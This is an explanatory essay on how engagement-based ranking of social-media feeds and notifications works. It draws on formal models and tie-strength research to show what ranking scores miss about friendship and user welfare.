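# What engagement-based ranking misses about friendship and human welfare

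## How feeds and notifications are ranked, and what a social tie is

Engagement-based ranking orders posts, suggested contacts and alerts on a social platform by how a user is likely to respond to them. Platforms record taps, comments, minutes watched and return visits, and use them as engagement proxies for whether a post benefited its reader, which they cannot observe directly. Most Facebook users have more posts waiting than they could get through in one sitting, so they see a friend's news only if it ranks high enough.

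Suppose Ana opens her feed and one slot near the top is free. Her friend Ben has posted that he is moving back to town after six years away, and a stranger has posted a video of a rusty axe being restored. Ana would probably watch the video for most of a minute. She would spend a few seconds on Ben's post, perhaps tap "like", and perhaps phone him that evening. The platform decides which post gets the slot by giving each one a number, the ranking score. The question is what that score leaves out about Ana's friendship with Ben and about how her life is going.

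Ben's post is connected content because Ana has friended him. The axe video is unconnected content because a recommendation algorithm picked it for her from an account she does not follow. The term "unconnected" comes from *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023), by Meta, which owns both platforms. In other documents, Meta calls the same kind of content "recommended".

### From a thousand posts to one order

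*How machine learning powers Facebook's News Feed ranking algorithm* (Facebook, 2021) describes how Facebook ranks posts. The system first gathers everything that a user's friends, groups and followed pages have posted since the user last logged in. It adds older posts the user hasn't seen, and posts the user has seen that friends have since started discussing. For the average user, this came to more than 1,000 posts a day. A lightweight model then narrows these to about 500.

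Larger models then make predictions about each remaining post. How likely is Ana to like it, to comment, to share it? The inputs include the type of post, its age, how often she has interacted with its author and whether the two have marked each other as family. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by the total:

$$\text{score} = w_1Y_1 + w_2Y_2 + \dots + w_kY_k$$

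Each *Y* is the predicted probability of one behaviour, or the predicted amount if the behaviour is measured in units such as minutes. Each *w* is the weight the platform gives that behaviour. A last pass separates similar items so that Ana does not get five videos in a row.

The company had a decent reason to rank at all. In a feed sorted by time, acquaintances who post constantly bury close friends who post twice a year. Users complained of this kind of loss for years. Backstrom, in *Helping Make Sure You Don’t Miss Stories from Friends*, a notice from 2016, explained that Facebook was moving friends' posts higher because people still worried about missing important updates. (How far those posts have since shrunk as a share of the feed is known from trial evidence.)

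Meta says Facebook's feed now uses over 100 prediction models and acknowledges that "no one prediction is a perfect gauge" of a post's value. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, lists predictions of how likely a user is to scroll past a post, click through to see who liked it, or show a "deep/strong intent to engage" with a particular connection. The inputs to that last prediction, which sounds like a measure of friendship, are the user's likes and comments on the connection's posts, the share of all her comments that go to that person, and how much she has searched for them. For posts from strangers, Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* lists predicted viewing time, likes, shares and screenshots.

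### Ben's post against the axe

Invented numbers make the arithmetic plain. Let a like weigh 1, a comment 15 and a minute watched 2. (Facebook's actual weights are known from internal documents.)

| Behaviour | Weight | Ben's post: predicted | Ben's post: points | Axe video: predicted | Axe video: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Comment | 15 | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.005 | 0.075 |
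| Minutes watched | 2 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.8 | 1.60 |
| **Score** | | | **0.85** | | **1.725** |

The axe video scores twice as high as Ben's post, although Ana is four times as likely to like Ben's post and six times as likely to comment on it. Nearly all of the video's score comes from watching time. If minutes had no weight, Ben's post would score 0.65 and the video 0.125. The two tie when a minute weighs 0.75. If the weight on minutes stayed the same, the weight on comments would have to exceed 50 for Ben's post to outscore the video.

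The choice of weights therefore determines which post gets the slot, and Ana's behaviour on the screen doesn't settle what the weights should be. Neither score includes the phone call that Ben's post might have prompted, because the call happens off the platform or in a different app. Adjusting the three weights can't add it.

Facebook surveys users about whether an interaction with a friend was meaningful or a post was worth their time. According to its 2021 account, it uses the answers to guide how much weight each prediction gets. Some models predict the survey answers. This is a real departure from counting taps, but the surveys cover only posts that people saw, so Ana cannot rate the post from Ben that never reached her.

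The example simplifies Facebook in one respect. Meta runs one AI system for connected posts and another for recommended ones, and inserts the recommended posts among the friends' posts after the friends' posts have been scored. Ben's post and the axe post are therefore combined at that later stage rather than ranked in a single list. On X, formerly Twitter, they would be ranked directly against each other. X describes a main feed that pools posts from followed accounts with posts from everywhere else and ranks them together by a weighted combination of predicted engagements.

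X also published its weights in August 2026, when it released its ranking code with the parameters filled in, according to a TechCrunch report carried in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Slashdot commenters objected that outsiders cannot check whether X runs the released code. Among about sixty predictions, JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of the code, gives a weight of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and 0.004 for each second of viewing. A post's total score is multiplied by 0.75 if the user does not follow the account that posted it. The weight on a reply to an original post rises from 5 to 20 when two people follow each other.

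With only those terms, Ana's invented probabilities give Ben a score of 0.724 and the axe about 0.18, so Ben gets the slot. But the bonus depends on the predicted reply, not on the friendship. If Ana reads her friends' news but hardly ever answers in public, so that her chance of replying is 0.1% instead of 3%, Ben's score drops to 0.144 and the axe gets the slot again, even though she may care about him just as much.

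JOPR explains that the weights in formulas of this kind multiply predicted probabilities for one viewer, not counts of what other people have done. A reply weight ten times the like weight therefore does not mean that one reply counts as much as ten likes, though it is often misread that way. Rare actions have low predicted probabilities, so they need large weights to have any noticeable effect. Facebook described it as a convenience of its linear formula that an action a person seldom takes automatically has little effect on her ranking. This suits friendship poorly, because some of the things that matter most between friends happen once in several years.

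These weights also become outdated quickly. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, written after an earlier release in 2023, noted that platforms change them often. According to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, the weight of a like had risen to 0.708 by December 2026, while the weight of a reply between mutual followers was still 20. Mick also found a new label that removes reply points from posts that try to attract replies, though he could not confirm that X had switched it on. If people write posts to provoke replies, a reply is weaker evidence of what readers value, and X evidently thinks this happens often enough to build a countermeasure.

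### The same arithmetic for notifications

A notification competes for Ana's attention when she is not on the platform. Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system* describes how notifications are selected. An event, such as a friend's new post, generates a candidate, and filters remove what Ana's settings exclude. The system then scores the candidate, compares it with a set of predictions, and either sends it or drops it. It repeats this step to determine whether the alert should also be pushed to her phone. The predictions include the chances that she will click, that she will open the app afterwards, and that the alert will lead her to turn push notifications off.

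A notification can be scored like a post in the feed, by multiplying each prediction by a weight and adding the results, with a negative weight on the chance that Ana turns notifications off. To be sent, the notification's total must exceed a threshold, whereas a post only has to outscore other posts. The negative weight gives Ana some protection against pestering, but it measures the platform's loss of a way to reach her. If a notification spoils her dinner and she doesn't change her settings, the score doesn't include that harm.

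Instagram adds a penalty for repetition. Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) explains that the underlying models aim at click-through rate and measures such as time spent, and that left to themselves they can send a person alert after alert about the same friend. The remedy multiplies the base score *R* by a factor *D* between 0 and 1:

$$\text{Score} = R \times D, \qquad D = \prod_i (1 - w_i\,p_i)$$

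In the basic version, *p* equals 1 if the candidate is too similar to a recent notification in some respect (same author, same type of content) and 0 otherwise, while *w* sets the size of the penalty. Suppose an alert about Ben's new story has a base score of 0.30, and Ana got a notification about Ben an hour ago. An author penalty of 0.5 lowers the alert's score to 0.15. If the alert also has the same type of content as the last one, a penalty of 0.2 lowers its score to 0.12, and the system sends a suggested reel with a base score of 0.20 instead.

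Meta reports that the change cut the daily volume of notifications and raised the click rate. Users plausibly benefit from fewer interruptions for the same level of interest. Still, the formula treats a run of news from one close friend the same way as a run of clips from one comedian. The click rate is weak evidence of whether Ana wants variety from her friends.

Platforms do not score everything they show. According to Meta's *Instagram Notifications AI system*, Instagram's ranking system does not cover notifications of messages, comments and connection requests. Facebook may put friends' comments at the top of a thread before it scores the others, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed Ranked Comments AI system*. In July 2026, X began favouring replies from people the user follows, a change Moon (2026) described as overdue in *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already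 follow*. In these cases the platform gives weight to the tie itself, but a follow or a friend request is a yes-or-no fact, and the relationships behind it vary widely.

### Strong, weak and dormant ties

Sociologists call a relationship between two people a tie. The standard account of how ties differ comes from *The Strength of Weak Ties* (Granovetter, 1973), which defines the strength of a tie as a "probably linear" combination of the time the two people spend together, the emotional intensity, the intimacy (mutual confiding) and the services they do for each other. Granovetter left the weights to later research.

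Granovetter's definition of tie strength is a weighted sum, like a ranking score, but the inputs differ. Facebook has a partial record of time, such as the minutes Ana spends on Ben's posts, but little information about whether he drove her to hospital. Granovetter also assumed for simplicity that ties are positive and run both ways, whereas a follow on X may run only one way.

A strong tie is a close friend or relative, and a weak tie is an acquaintance. Granovetter counted a tie as absent if two people only nod to each other in the street. A dormant tie is a relationship that was once active but now has no contact. The term came after Granovetter's paper. Tie maintenance is the contact and effort that keep a relationship from becoming dormant.

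Granovetter's argument gives a reason to doubt that a good feed would simply favour strong ties. If Ana is close to both Ben and Carla, they will probably meet, because both spend a lot of time with her and people tend to resemble their close friends. Strong ties therefore form clusters in which everyone hears the same things. A tie that is the only path between two clusters, which Granovetter called a bridge, can hardly be strong, because a strong tie would soon produce other links around it. Bridges are therefore weak ties, although most weak ties are not bridges. Sole paths are rare in large networks, so he extended the point to "local bridges", ties that provide by far the shortest route. If people tell a rumour only to close friends, it keeps returning to the same people and spreads less far than if they tell acquaintances.

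His own evidence came from professional, technical and managerial workers in a Boston suburb who had recently changed jobs. Of 54 who had found the job through a personal contact, 16.7% had been seeing that contact often at the time, 55.6% occasionally and 27.8% rarely. Close friends presumably had more reason to help, but acquaintances knew of openings that the job seeker's own circle did not.

The figures are weaker evidence than their fame suggests. "Often" meant at least twice a week and "occasionally" meant less than that but more than once a year, so a friend who came to dinner every Sunday counted as occasional. Granovetter acknowledged that frequency of contact measured only the first of his four components, though he thought his interviews supported the rest. He also reported an objection from his colleague Donald Light, who argued that most of anyone's ties are weak, so most job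 news would arrive through weak ties even if each were no more useful than a strong one. Granovetter called the objection inconclusive because he had no data on how many acquaintances people have. These problems weaken the percentages more than the structural argument, which is about information and gives no reason to think that acquaintances can substitute for close friends when someone is ill or lonely.

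Several of the contacts in that study were old college friends, former workmates or past employers. Chance meetings or mutual friends had revived the connection, and Granovetter found it remarkable that crucial information came from people "whose very existence they have forgotten". A feed could also revive old connections, and Ben's post about moving home is the kind of news that would do it. But the models learn from past interaction. If Ana has not searched for Ben or liked or commented on his posts in years, her predicted response to him is likely to be low. The feed may then not show her his post, even though it would be useful because they have lost touch.

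### Three senses of welfare

We can't say that a ranking serves Ana badly without some idea of what would serve her well. Welfare means how well a person's life goes, and social media researchers use the word in three senses, which roughly correspond to hedonism, desire theories and objective-list theories in philosophy.

The most familiar view of welfare is that Ana is better off if she feels happier and less anxious or lonely. Researchers measure this by asking her, either in a questionnaire at the end of a study or by text message during the day. In experiments where people are paid to leave a platform, researchers rely heavily on such questions. Many also ask about life satisfaction, which combines a feeling with a judgment about how one's life is going.

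Considered preferences are what Ana would choose on reflection. Her behaviour may suggest that she wants axe videos, even though she says, when asked, that she would rather have heard about Ben. Economists call what her behaviour shows a revealed preference and what she says a stated preference. Both can mislead, because people click on impulse and give survey answers that flatter them. Evidence about considered preferences includes answers to Facebook's question about whether a post was worth the user's time, and tests of feeds built on what users say they want.

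Welfare can also mean the state of a person's relationships, such as whether Ana has people she can confide in, whether they stay in touch, and whether they would help if she needed it. Studies of social ties measure closeness, contact and support. This sense of welfare includes relational value, the good that a relationship does or holds for both people in it. Ana's ranking score concerns her own responses, but Ben, alone in a half-empty flat in his first week back, also has a stake in whether she sees his post. Some of Facebook's models also predict other people's responses, such as how many further comments a post will draw if Ana comments on it, but these are also counts of activity.

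The three can diverge within a single evening. The axe video may cheer Ana up a little. A long call with Ben may leave her tired and sad if he is moving home because of a divorce, though she may be glad afterwards that she made it. A study measuring her mood that night would record a drop, even though she and Ben might well report feeling closer a month later.

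## Formal models of why engagement and welfare can part

A ranking score leaves out whatever users do off the platform, such as phoning a friend. The behaviour that platforms do record can also mislead them, even if their only aim is to benefit users. Economists and computer scientists have used small mathematical models to show how this can happen. These models can't be used to measure the gap between engagement and welfare on Facebook or X, but they help identify the conditions under which a gap would open or close.

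### Staying longer than one wants

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest eat nearly all the potato chips, concludes that she loves them, and refills the bowl. She may love them, or she may have been hoping someone would move the bowl out of reach. Like the well-meaning host, the platform in their model tries to maximize users' welfare, but it can observe only how long they stay. Any harm in the model therefore comes from treating behaviour as preference, not from the pursuit of advertising money.

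The user has two selves. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, taking into account how the visit is likely to go. The impulsive self reacts to the item just seen, and if the item appeals to it, the user is on to the next one before the reflective self has a say. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's values as the user's real ones, so welfare here means considered preferences. Four quantities describe a visit:

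- *v̄* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while she is still interested.
- *W* is the value of what she could have done instead of viewing one item.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- *p* is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, which the paper calls "moreishness".

At first Ana gains *v̄* − *W* per item, and this lasts for 1/(1−*q*) items on average. Then her reflective self has had enough, but the impulsive self may keep her scrolling for another *p*/(1−*p*) items on average. Each of these gives her nothing and costs her *W*. Her expected net welfare *S* and the expected number of items she views, *T*, are therefore:

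$$E[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If *S* would be negative, she doesn't open the app, and both are zero. The table puts invented numbers into these formulas, with *W* = 1 throughout.

| Content | *p* | *q* | *v̄* | Items viewed | Net welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.75 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 3 | 8 | 4 |
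| As moreish as she will tolerate | 8/9 | 0.75 | 3 | 12 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.875 | 3 | 8 | 16 |
| Padded | 0 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 10 | 5 |

When moreishness rises from 0 to 0.8, Ana views twice as many items and gets half as much out of the visit. If the content had instead held her real interest long enough for her to view the same eight items, her welfare would have doubled. The platform records eight items in both cases, so it can't distinguish them by session length alone.

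A platform that keeps raising *p* as long as engagement rises will reach 8/9, where Ana views twelve items and gains nothing. If *p* goes any higher, she quits abruptly. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in general, when only moreishness varies, the content that maximizes engagement leaves the user with a net gain of exactly zero.

The problem of padded content, such as a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done, can arise even if the user has no impulsive self. The paper proves that when maximizing engagement lowers the user's welfare, the content must be either more moreish than the content that is best for her, or interesting for longer but worth less per item. A little more moreishness can help if it comes with more enjoyable content. If nothing on offer is very moreish and all items are worth about the same, maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing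 welfare. But friends' posts plainly differ in worth. Ben's news that he is moving home is worth more than a photograph of his lunch, though both arrive in the same format.

The model has one user, who forms no habits and correctly predicts how a typical visit will go. That last assumption is optimistic. Someone who underestimates how long she will scroll will keep opening the app after it has stopped being worth it.

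Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, build on this work by giving each item two properties, its lasting value to the user and its immediate pull, and by accounting for what else the user could be doing. One of the researchers ordered "Lawrence of Arabia" on DVD from Netflix, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight. Recommending only items with high lasting value is therefore not a solution, because people may not choose them. The researchers say their results fit YouTube and Netflix better than social networks, where a user has more or less consumed a post by the time she has seen it.

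### Present bias and four kinds of feed

Ana also posts, and what she reads matters to other people. *Auctioning Attention on Social Networks* (Lee and Sundaram, August 2026) simulates a network in which everyone both reads and posts. It measures readers' welfare as their interest in the posts they see, minus a penalty for the attention they spend. Posters' welfare is the value they place on the attention their posts receive. The platform's welfare is the number of views, and society's welfare is the quality of the posts seen, where low quality means toxicity or misinformation.

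| Feed | How it orders posts | Whom it serves best |
|---|---|---|
| Affinity | By the reader's interest, highest first | The platform |
| Consumer | The same, until reading on stops being worthwhile; then a dull post | Readers |
| Quality | By quality, highest first | Society |
| Auction | By posters' bids | Posters |

The affinity feed, which stands in for engagement-based ranking, and the consumer feed start with the same posts in the same order. They differ only in when they let the reader go. This matters because of present bias, the tendency to give too little weight to costs that are not immediate. In the model, a reader who has just seen a post goes on to the next one if

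$$I - \beta\,c(R+1) \ge 0$$

where *I* is her interest in the post she has just seen, *c*(*R*+1) is the cost of attending to the next one, and β is the share of that cost she takes into account. A fully rational reader has β = 1.

In the paper's small test networks, the costs of the first five posts are 0, 0.25, 1, 2.25 and 4. Suppose Ana's interest in every post is 0.8. With β = 1, she stops after two posts, having gained 0.8 + 0.55 = 1.35. With β = 0.3, she reads four and ends at −0.3, because the costs of the third and fourth exceed her interest in them. The platform counts twice as many views. If the consumer feed puts a dull post that interests her at only 0.2 in third place, she leaves at that point with 0.55.

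In the simulations, the choice of feed mainly affected the welfare of readers with moderate present bias. Fully rational readers stopped at the same point on every feed, and the most biased readers read nearly everything regardless of order. A better order may therefore help people with the worst self-control the least. They might need a limit on the number of posts instead.

The paper's own proposal is the auction, in which each poster reports how much a post matters to them and an automatic bidder spends their credits on places in followers' feeds. Ben could in effect report that his move home matters more to him than anything else he has posted this year, information that a prediction of Ana's clicks doesn't include. On a real email network of 1,005 people, the auction gave posters 36.3% more welfare on average than the other three feeds.

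This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the auction is the only one of the four that collects the values Lee and Sundaram use to score posters' welfare. They also assume that posters know what their posts are worth to them and that nobody makes or loses a connection. Groups that misreported their values together gained but made everyone else worse off, and a tax on low-quality posts reduced this without ending it. Wanting attention is also a poor guide to friendship, since a stranger promoting a course would bid high too.

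### Things worth a great deal to a few people

Engagement can be a misleading measure of welfare even when users have no weakness of will. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a platform that offers a user two items at each visit. She picks one of them or does something else, whichever she values most. Popular items are worth about 1 to everyone. Niche items are worth −1 to most people and a lot to a few, with an average of zero. If one person in twenty loves them, they are worth 19 to that person. Each item's value also varies somewhat at random from visit to visit.

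Engagement here is the chance that a user takes something she is offered. When she is offered two popular items, that chance is about 84% per visit. For someone who loves niche items, a perfect recommendation can raise engagement only from 84% to 100%, although it may multiply her welfare several times. For everyone else, replacing one popular item with a niche one lowers engagement to about 76%. If users who love niche items are rare enough, the policy that maximizes engagement never shows niche items, so the platform never finds out who would love them.

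Besbes and colleagues compare this with a policy that offers one item of each type and returns to popular items once the user's choices suggest that she is not a niche-lover. If the platform cares only about the present visit, the mixed policy lowers engagement by 10.6% and raises users' welfare by 29.3%. If it values each visit at 99% of the one before, engagement falls by 0.12% and welfare rises by 53.4%. A patient platform loses so little engagement because most people need only a visit or so of testing.

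The model's results depend heavily on the assumption that niche items always average zero value across users. Niche items must therefore be worth more to each niche-lover when there are fewer niche-lovers. They are worth 19 if one person in twenty loves them and 999 if one in a thousand does. Real tastes needn't become more intense as they become rarer. The model also has only two types of item, and users never tire of either. In further simulations, the mixed approach still greatly improved welfare where few users valued niche items, even though the platform did not know how tastes were distributed.

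Ben's post is a niche item in this sense, worth a lot to perhaps six people and nothing to the rest of his contacts. The platform in the model can learn a user's taste by offering niche items repeatedly, but Ben moves home only once, so a platform can't learn in this way who values his news.

### What a friendship adds

Most of these models count only the reader's gain. In an example with invented units, Ana has posted and Ben is reading. Showing Ben her post gives him 1 unit and gives Ana 3, because he replies. Showing him a video gives him 2 and Ana 0. A ranker that uses only Ben's behaviour picks the video, so together they get 2 units instead of 4.

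Ben has no impulsive self in this example, and the platform has measured his enjoyment perfectly. If someone asked him which item he would rather see, he might truthfully say the video, so a survey about his own feed would not reveal the loss either.

Now suppose Ana's feed can also show her either a post by Ben or a video. Each of them gets 1 from reading the other's post or 2 from watching a video, plus 3 if the other reads theirs and replies.

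| | Ana's feed shows Ben's post | Ana's feed shows a video |
|---|---|---|
| **Ben's feed shows Ana's post** | Ana 4, Ben 4 | Ana 5, Ben 1 |
| **Ben's feed shows a video** | Ana 1, Ben 5 | Ana 2, Ben 2 |

Ana does better with a video in her feed whatever Ben's feed shows, and the same is true for Ben. If each feed shows what is best for its own reader, Ana and Ben each get 2, when both could have had 4. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The result depends on how much a reply is worth to the person who receives it. The value of 3 used here is a guess about how much it matters to hear back from a friend. If a reply were worth less than 1, the videos would be the right choice.

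Friends can get around such dilemmas by trading attention. *The Production and Consumption of Social Media* (Filippas and Horton, 2021) models users who value receiving attention as well as reading, and who agree to become each other's audience. Ana reads Ben's posts partly because he reads hers. But if a ranked feed doesn't show her one of his posts, she can't keep her side of the bargain, and Ben can't tell whether she ignored the post or never saw it.

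A platform can add the poster to the score, and LinkedIn has. Tu, Lo and colleagues (2019), in *Feedback Shaping*, describe the formula, here slightly simplified:

$$\text{score} = \alpha \times (\text{reader's benefit}) + (1-\alpha) \times P(\text{reader responds}) \times C$$

*C* is how much one more response would raise the chance that the poster posts again. LinkedIn estimates it from past behaviour. It tends to be higher for people who have had little feedback, so a first reply counts for more than the hundredth. With the invented units, a score of this kind gives Ana's post 3 − 2α and the video 2α, so Ben sees her post as long as *C* has more than a quarter of the weight.

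An early version of the idea raised the number of people who kept posting by 5.26%. LinkedIn detected this by changing the feeds of a poster's connections rather than the poster's own, because a standard test would have missed effects that pass from one user to another. The newer model added another 3.5%, but that increase could have been due to chance.

Of the formulas in these papers, LinkedIn's comes closest to a working score for two people, but it still falls short of measuring relational value. *C* predicts whether Ana will post again, which she might do out of loneliness as easily as satisfaction. It also has the same value whoever responds, so a reply from Ben counts no more than one from a recruiter. Tu and colleagues chose α so that measures of readers' engagement would not fall. In the illustration, Ben loses 1 unit when he is shown Ana's post, so a platform with that rule could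 show him the post only if it made up the loss elsewhere.

Leaving a good out of the score can reduce overall welfare. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) gives the example of a feed with four goods (advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being) that compete for limited attention. The best split provides 5 units of each, 20 in all. A system that optimizes only revenue and engagement quality ends up with about 7 units of each and none of the other two, about 14 in all. Overall welfare rises at first, then falls as the system takes attention away from diversity and community well-being.

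### Whether long-run retention corrects the loss

A platform wants its users to return next year. If the feed wastes Ana's time or leaves her posts unanswered, she will presumably come less often, so a platform that optimizes for return visits rather than time spent tonight has a reason to fix the feed. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, takes roughly this view. It accepts that higher retention should reflect greater consumer welfare, but makes no precise claims about welfare.

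There is good evidence that demoting low-quality content sometimes raises engagement in the long run, even when it lowers it at first. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, collected examples at a workshop of academics and platform staff. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy", watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but up after three months. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer penalties for clickbait and similar material, and their activity was higher after a month but lower after two years. Tests of new features typically run for one or two weeks, so a company that relied on them alone would have drawn the wrong conclusion in both cases.

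In both, the person who saw the bad content was the one who eventually cut back. In the model of two selves, this kind of correction also requires that users have a good enough alternative. With the numbers used earlier and no moreishness, Ana opens the app as long as her alternative is worth less than 3 per item. When moreishness rises to 0.8, she opens it only if her alternative is worth less than 1.5. People with better alternatives leave first, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms track how many people come as well as how long they stay. But if most users' alternatives are worth about 1, those users stay, even though each has lost half of what they used to gain. Retention shows only that a visit is worth more to users than their alternative, which is a much lower standard than being good for them.

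Engagement can also be the wrong goal altogether. Anwar and colleagues give the example of a student who is putting off revising for an exam. It may be best to recommend nothing to her, but a platform that maximizes return visits has little reason to do that.

The choice model of Besbes and colleagues implies that a platform that values each visit at 99% of the one before gains engagement by testing for a niche taste if more than about one user in 160 has it. At 99.9%, the threshold is about one in 1,600. However patient the platform is, some tastes are too rare for testing to increase engagement, and under the paper's assumptions the resulting welfare loss doesn't shrink as those tastes get rarer.

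In the two-person case, Ben has no reason to leave, because he got the item he preferred. The loss falls on Ana, who may post less and eventually leave. A platform that tracks posters, as LinkedIn does, could detect this. Most don't seem to look for it, since the long-running comparisons with chronological feeds that Cunningham and colleagues describe measured effects only on the people whose feeds had changed.

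The cause would be hard to trace in any case. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) explains that return visits are sparse, delayed and only partly attributable to any one recommendation. Only about 4% of the low-engagement users in that study moved to sustained higher use. The paper proposes finding behaviours that appear sooner and tend to precede a lasting return, then optimizing for those. This again relies on engagement proxies, now for retention instead of welfare. If Ana gives up in April, the reason may be a string of posts that her friends' feeds didn't show them the previous autumn, which her own record of recommendations wouldn't show.

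Ana may also stay even though she is worse off, because leaving alone would cut her off from friends who remain. Experiments that pay people to leave a platform have found that some users would prefer everyone to quit together. Or she may leave because things have gone well. If Ben's move means they have dinner every Thursday, both may open the app less, and a platform would record that as a failure of retention.

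Platforms can't easily tell which of these is happening by asking users how their lives are going. According to Cunningham and colleagues, changes in ranking typically move broad measures such as general well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months (a standard deviation is the typical spread of scores among people). Most experiments are too small to detect an effect of that size.

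## Surveys, interviews and panel studies of online ties

Friendships fade even when no feed is involved. *Managing Relationship Decay* (Roberts and Dunbar, 2015) followed 25 students from a large English city for 18 months, starting in their last year of school. In the first, ninth and eighteenth months, each student listed all their living relatives and every friend or acquaintance they had contact details for, and rated how close they felt to each on a scale from 1 to 10. The lists included 1,291 people in total.

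The students grew closer to their relatives and less close to their friends. Roberts and Dunbar also asked whom each student would turn to in severe distress and whose death would devastate them, and called these people the inner layer. Of the 142 friends who began in the inner layer, 69 (48.6%) were still in it at the end, compared with 102 of 145 relatives (70.3%). Only 42 of the 627 friends who began outside the inner layer had moved into it by the end.

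Friendships that were old or close at the start faded as fast as the rest, and whether the student had left town made no difference. The more new friends a student had made by the ninth month, the more closeness to the old ones fell over the next nine months. Talking often did most to slow the decline for women, and doing things together, such as playing sport or going to the cinema, did most for men. *The costs of family and friends* (2011) had already reported that friendships weaken more than family ties when contact drops.

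This is a small group at an age when friendships are under unusual strain. The students presumably also stopped ringing people they no longer cared about, so the link between contact and closeness must partly reflect the effect of closeness on contact. But if contact does sustain friendships, a post from an old friend has some value as a reason to get in touch, probably more than a post from a cousin, though liking the post is a poor substitute for talking or going out.

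### What is left after years of silence

A lapsed tie keeps most of its value for some purposes. In *Dormant Ties*, Levin, Walter and Murnighan (2011) asked 224 executives on MBA courses to seek advice on a major work project from two people they had not communicated with for at least three years, one formerly close and one formerly distant. The 129 who completed both surveys rated this advice and advice from two people they were already consulting.

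| Contact | Usefulness of the advice | Unexpected insights | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current, close | 5.63 | 5.07 | 5.86 |
| Current, distant | 5.20 | 4.94 | 4.17 |
| Dormant, once close | 5.70 | 5.72 | 5.47 |
| Dormant, once distant | 5.59 | 5.93 | 4.50 |

Advice from people the executives had lost touch with was about as useful as advice from close current contacts, and more of it was unexpected. The executives also still largely trusted the people they had once been close to. Levin and colleagues worried that the executives had picked their two best prospects, so they asked another 116 executives to rank ten people they had lost touch with, then approach their first choice and one of the other nine, drawn at random. Among the 95 who reported back, a contact's rank had almost no bearing on how useful the advice was.

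Reconnecting was a course requirement, so the study doesn't show that people would do it unprompted. It also measured usefulness by help with work. One executive had an emotional conversation with an old friend, "as if we had been talking regularly for the past seven years", but it counted as one of the few reconnections that were not useful because it didn't help with the project.

### How well activity on a platform reveals closeness

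A platform that wanted to favour close friends would first have to identify them. Gilbert and Karahalios (2009), in *Predicting Tie Strength With Social Media*, tried this on an early version of Facebook, where friends wrote on each other's public "walls". In a lab, 35 participants, mostly University of Illinois students and staff, used a slider to rate a random selection of their Facebook friends, covering 2,184 friendships in total. A script collected dozens of facts about each friendship, such as the number of words exchanged, the days since the last message and the number of mutual friends.

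The model is mostly a weighted sum of these facts, with extra terms for how the facts combine and for how close the participant was to the mutual friends. The weights come from fitting the sum to participants' own ratings of their friends. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's predictions were off by 0.1 on average, and it correctly classified 87.2% of the friends as strong or weak ties.

These figures probably overstate the model's accuracy, because Gilbert and Karahalios tested it on the same friendships they had used to fit it. They argued that such a constrained model needed no separate test. Even on those friendships, it accounted for only about half of the variation in the ratings. The researchers then interviewed participants about the friends for whom the model's predictions had been least accurate.

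| Friend | Rating | Prediction | Why the model went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close friend from school | 0.96 | 0.47 | They keep in touch by phone, email and instant message |
| Professor who stops to chat | 0.85 | 0.41 | The tie is strong only in comparison with other professional contacts |
| Former neighbour | 0.80 | 0.28 | She writes from her three-year-old son's account |
| Former boyfriend | 0.60 | 0.11 | They have hardly spoken for six years, but the participant hopes to be friends again |
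| Near-stranger from the same school | 0 | 0.44 | They have many mutual friends |

More data would correct some of these errors. A company that also ran the two school friends' messaging app would have been much more likely to notice how close they were. The former boyfriend is a harder case, because the model was right about the past. Six years of near-silence is good evidence that a tie is dormant, but weak evidence of whether she would like to hear from him.

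Jones, Settle and colleagues (2013), a team that included a Facebook data scientist, used a larger sample in *Inferring Tie Strength from Online Directed Behavior*. They advertised on Facebook for people willing to name their closest friends in real life. For each of 789 users, they compared the first friend named with another Facebook friend picked at random. Over six months, users wrote an average of 37.5 comments on their closest friend's posts and 2.0 on the other friend's. A model using 14 such measures identified the closest friend 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Simply adding up the interactions was right 82% of the time, and public wall posts were as informative as private messages.

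Frequent interaction is a good sign of closeness, but a lack of it is a less reliable sign of distance. The model wrongly flagged 47 of the 789 others as closest friends, while it missed 207 of the 789 actual closest friends, about one in four.

The test was easier than a platform's task would be, because half of the pairs tested were closest friends. Suppose Ana has 150 Facebook friends, one of whom is her closest. At the same error rates, the model would flag about nine of the other 149 and have a 26% chance of missing her closest friend. Some of those nine might well be good friends too, since the comparison group excluded only the first person each user had named. The model could give Ana a sensible shortlist but could not reliably identify her closest friend.

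In another 736 cases, Jones and colleagues could not match the friend to anyone on the user's friend list. Some users had misspelt the name or left it incomplete, and others had named someone who had no Facebook account and so was missing from all of the platform's counts.

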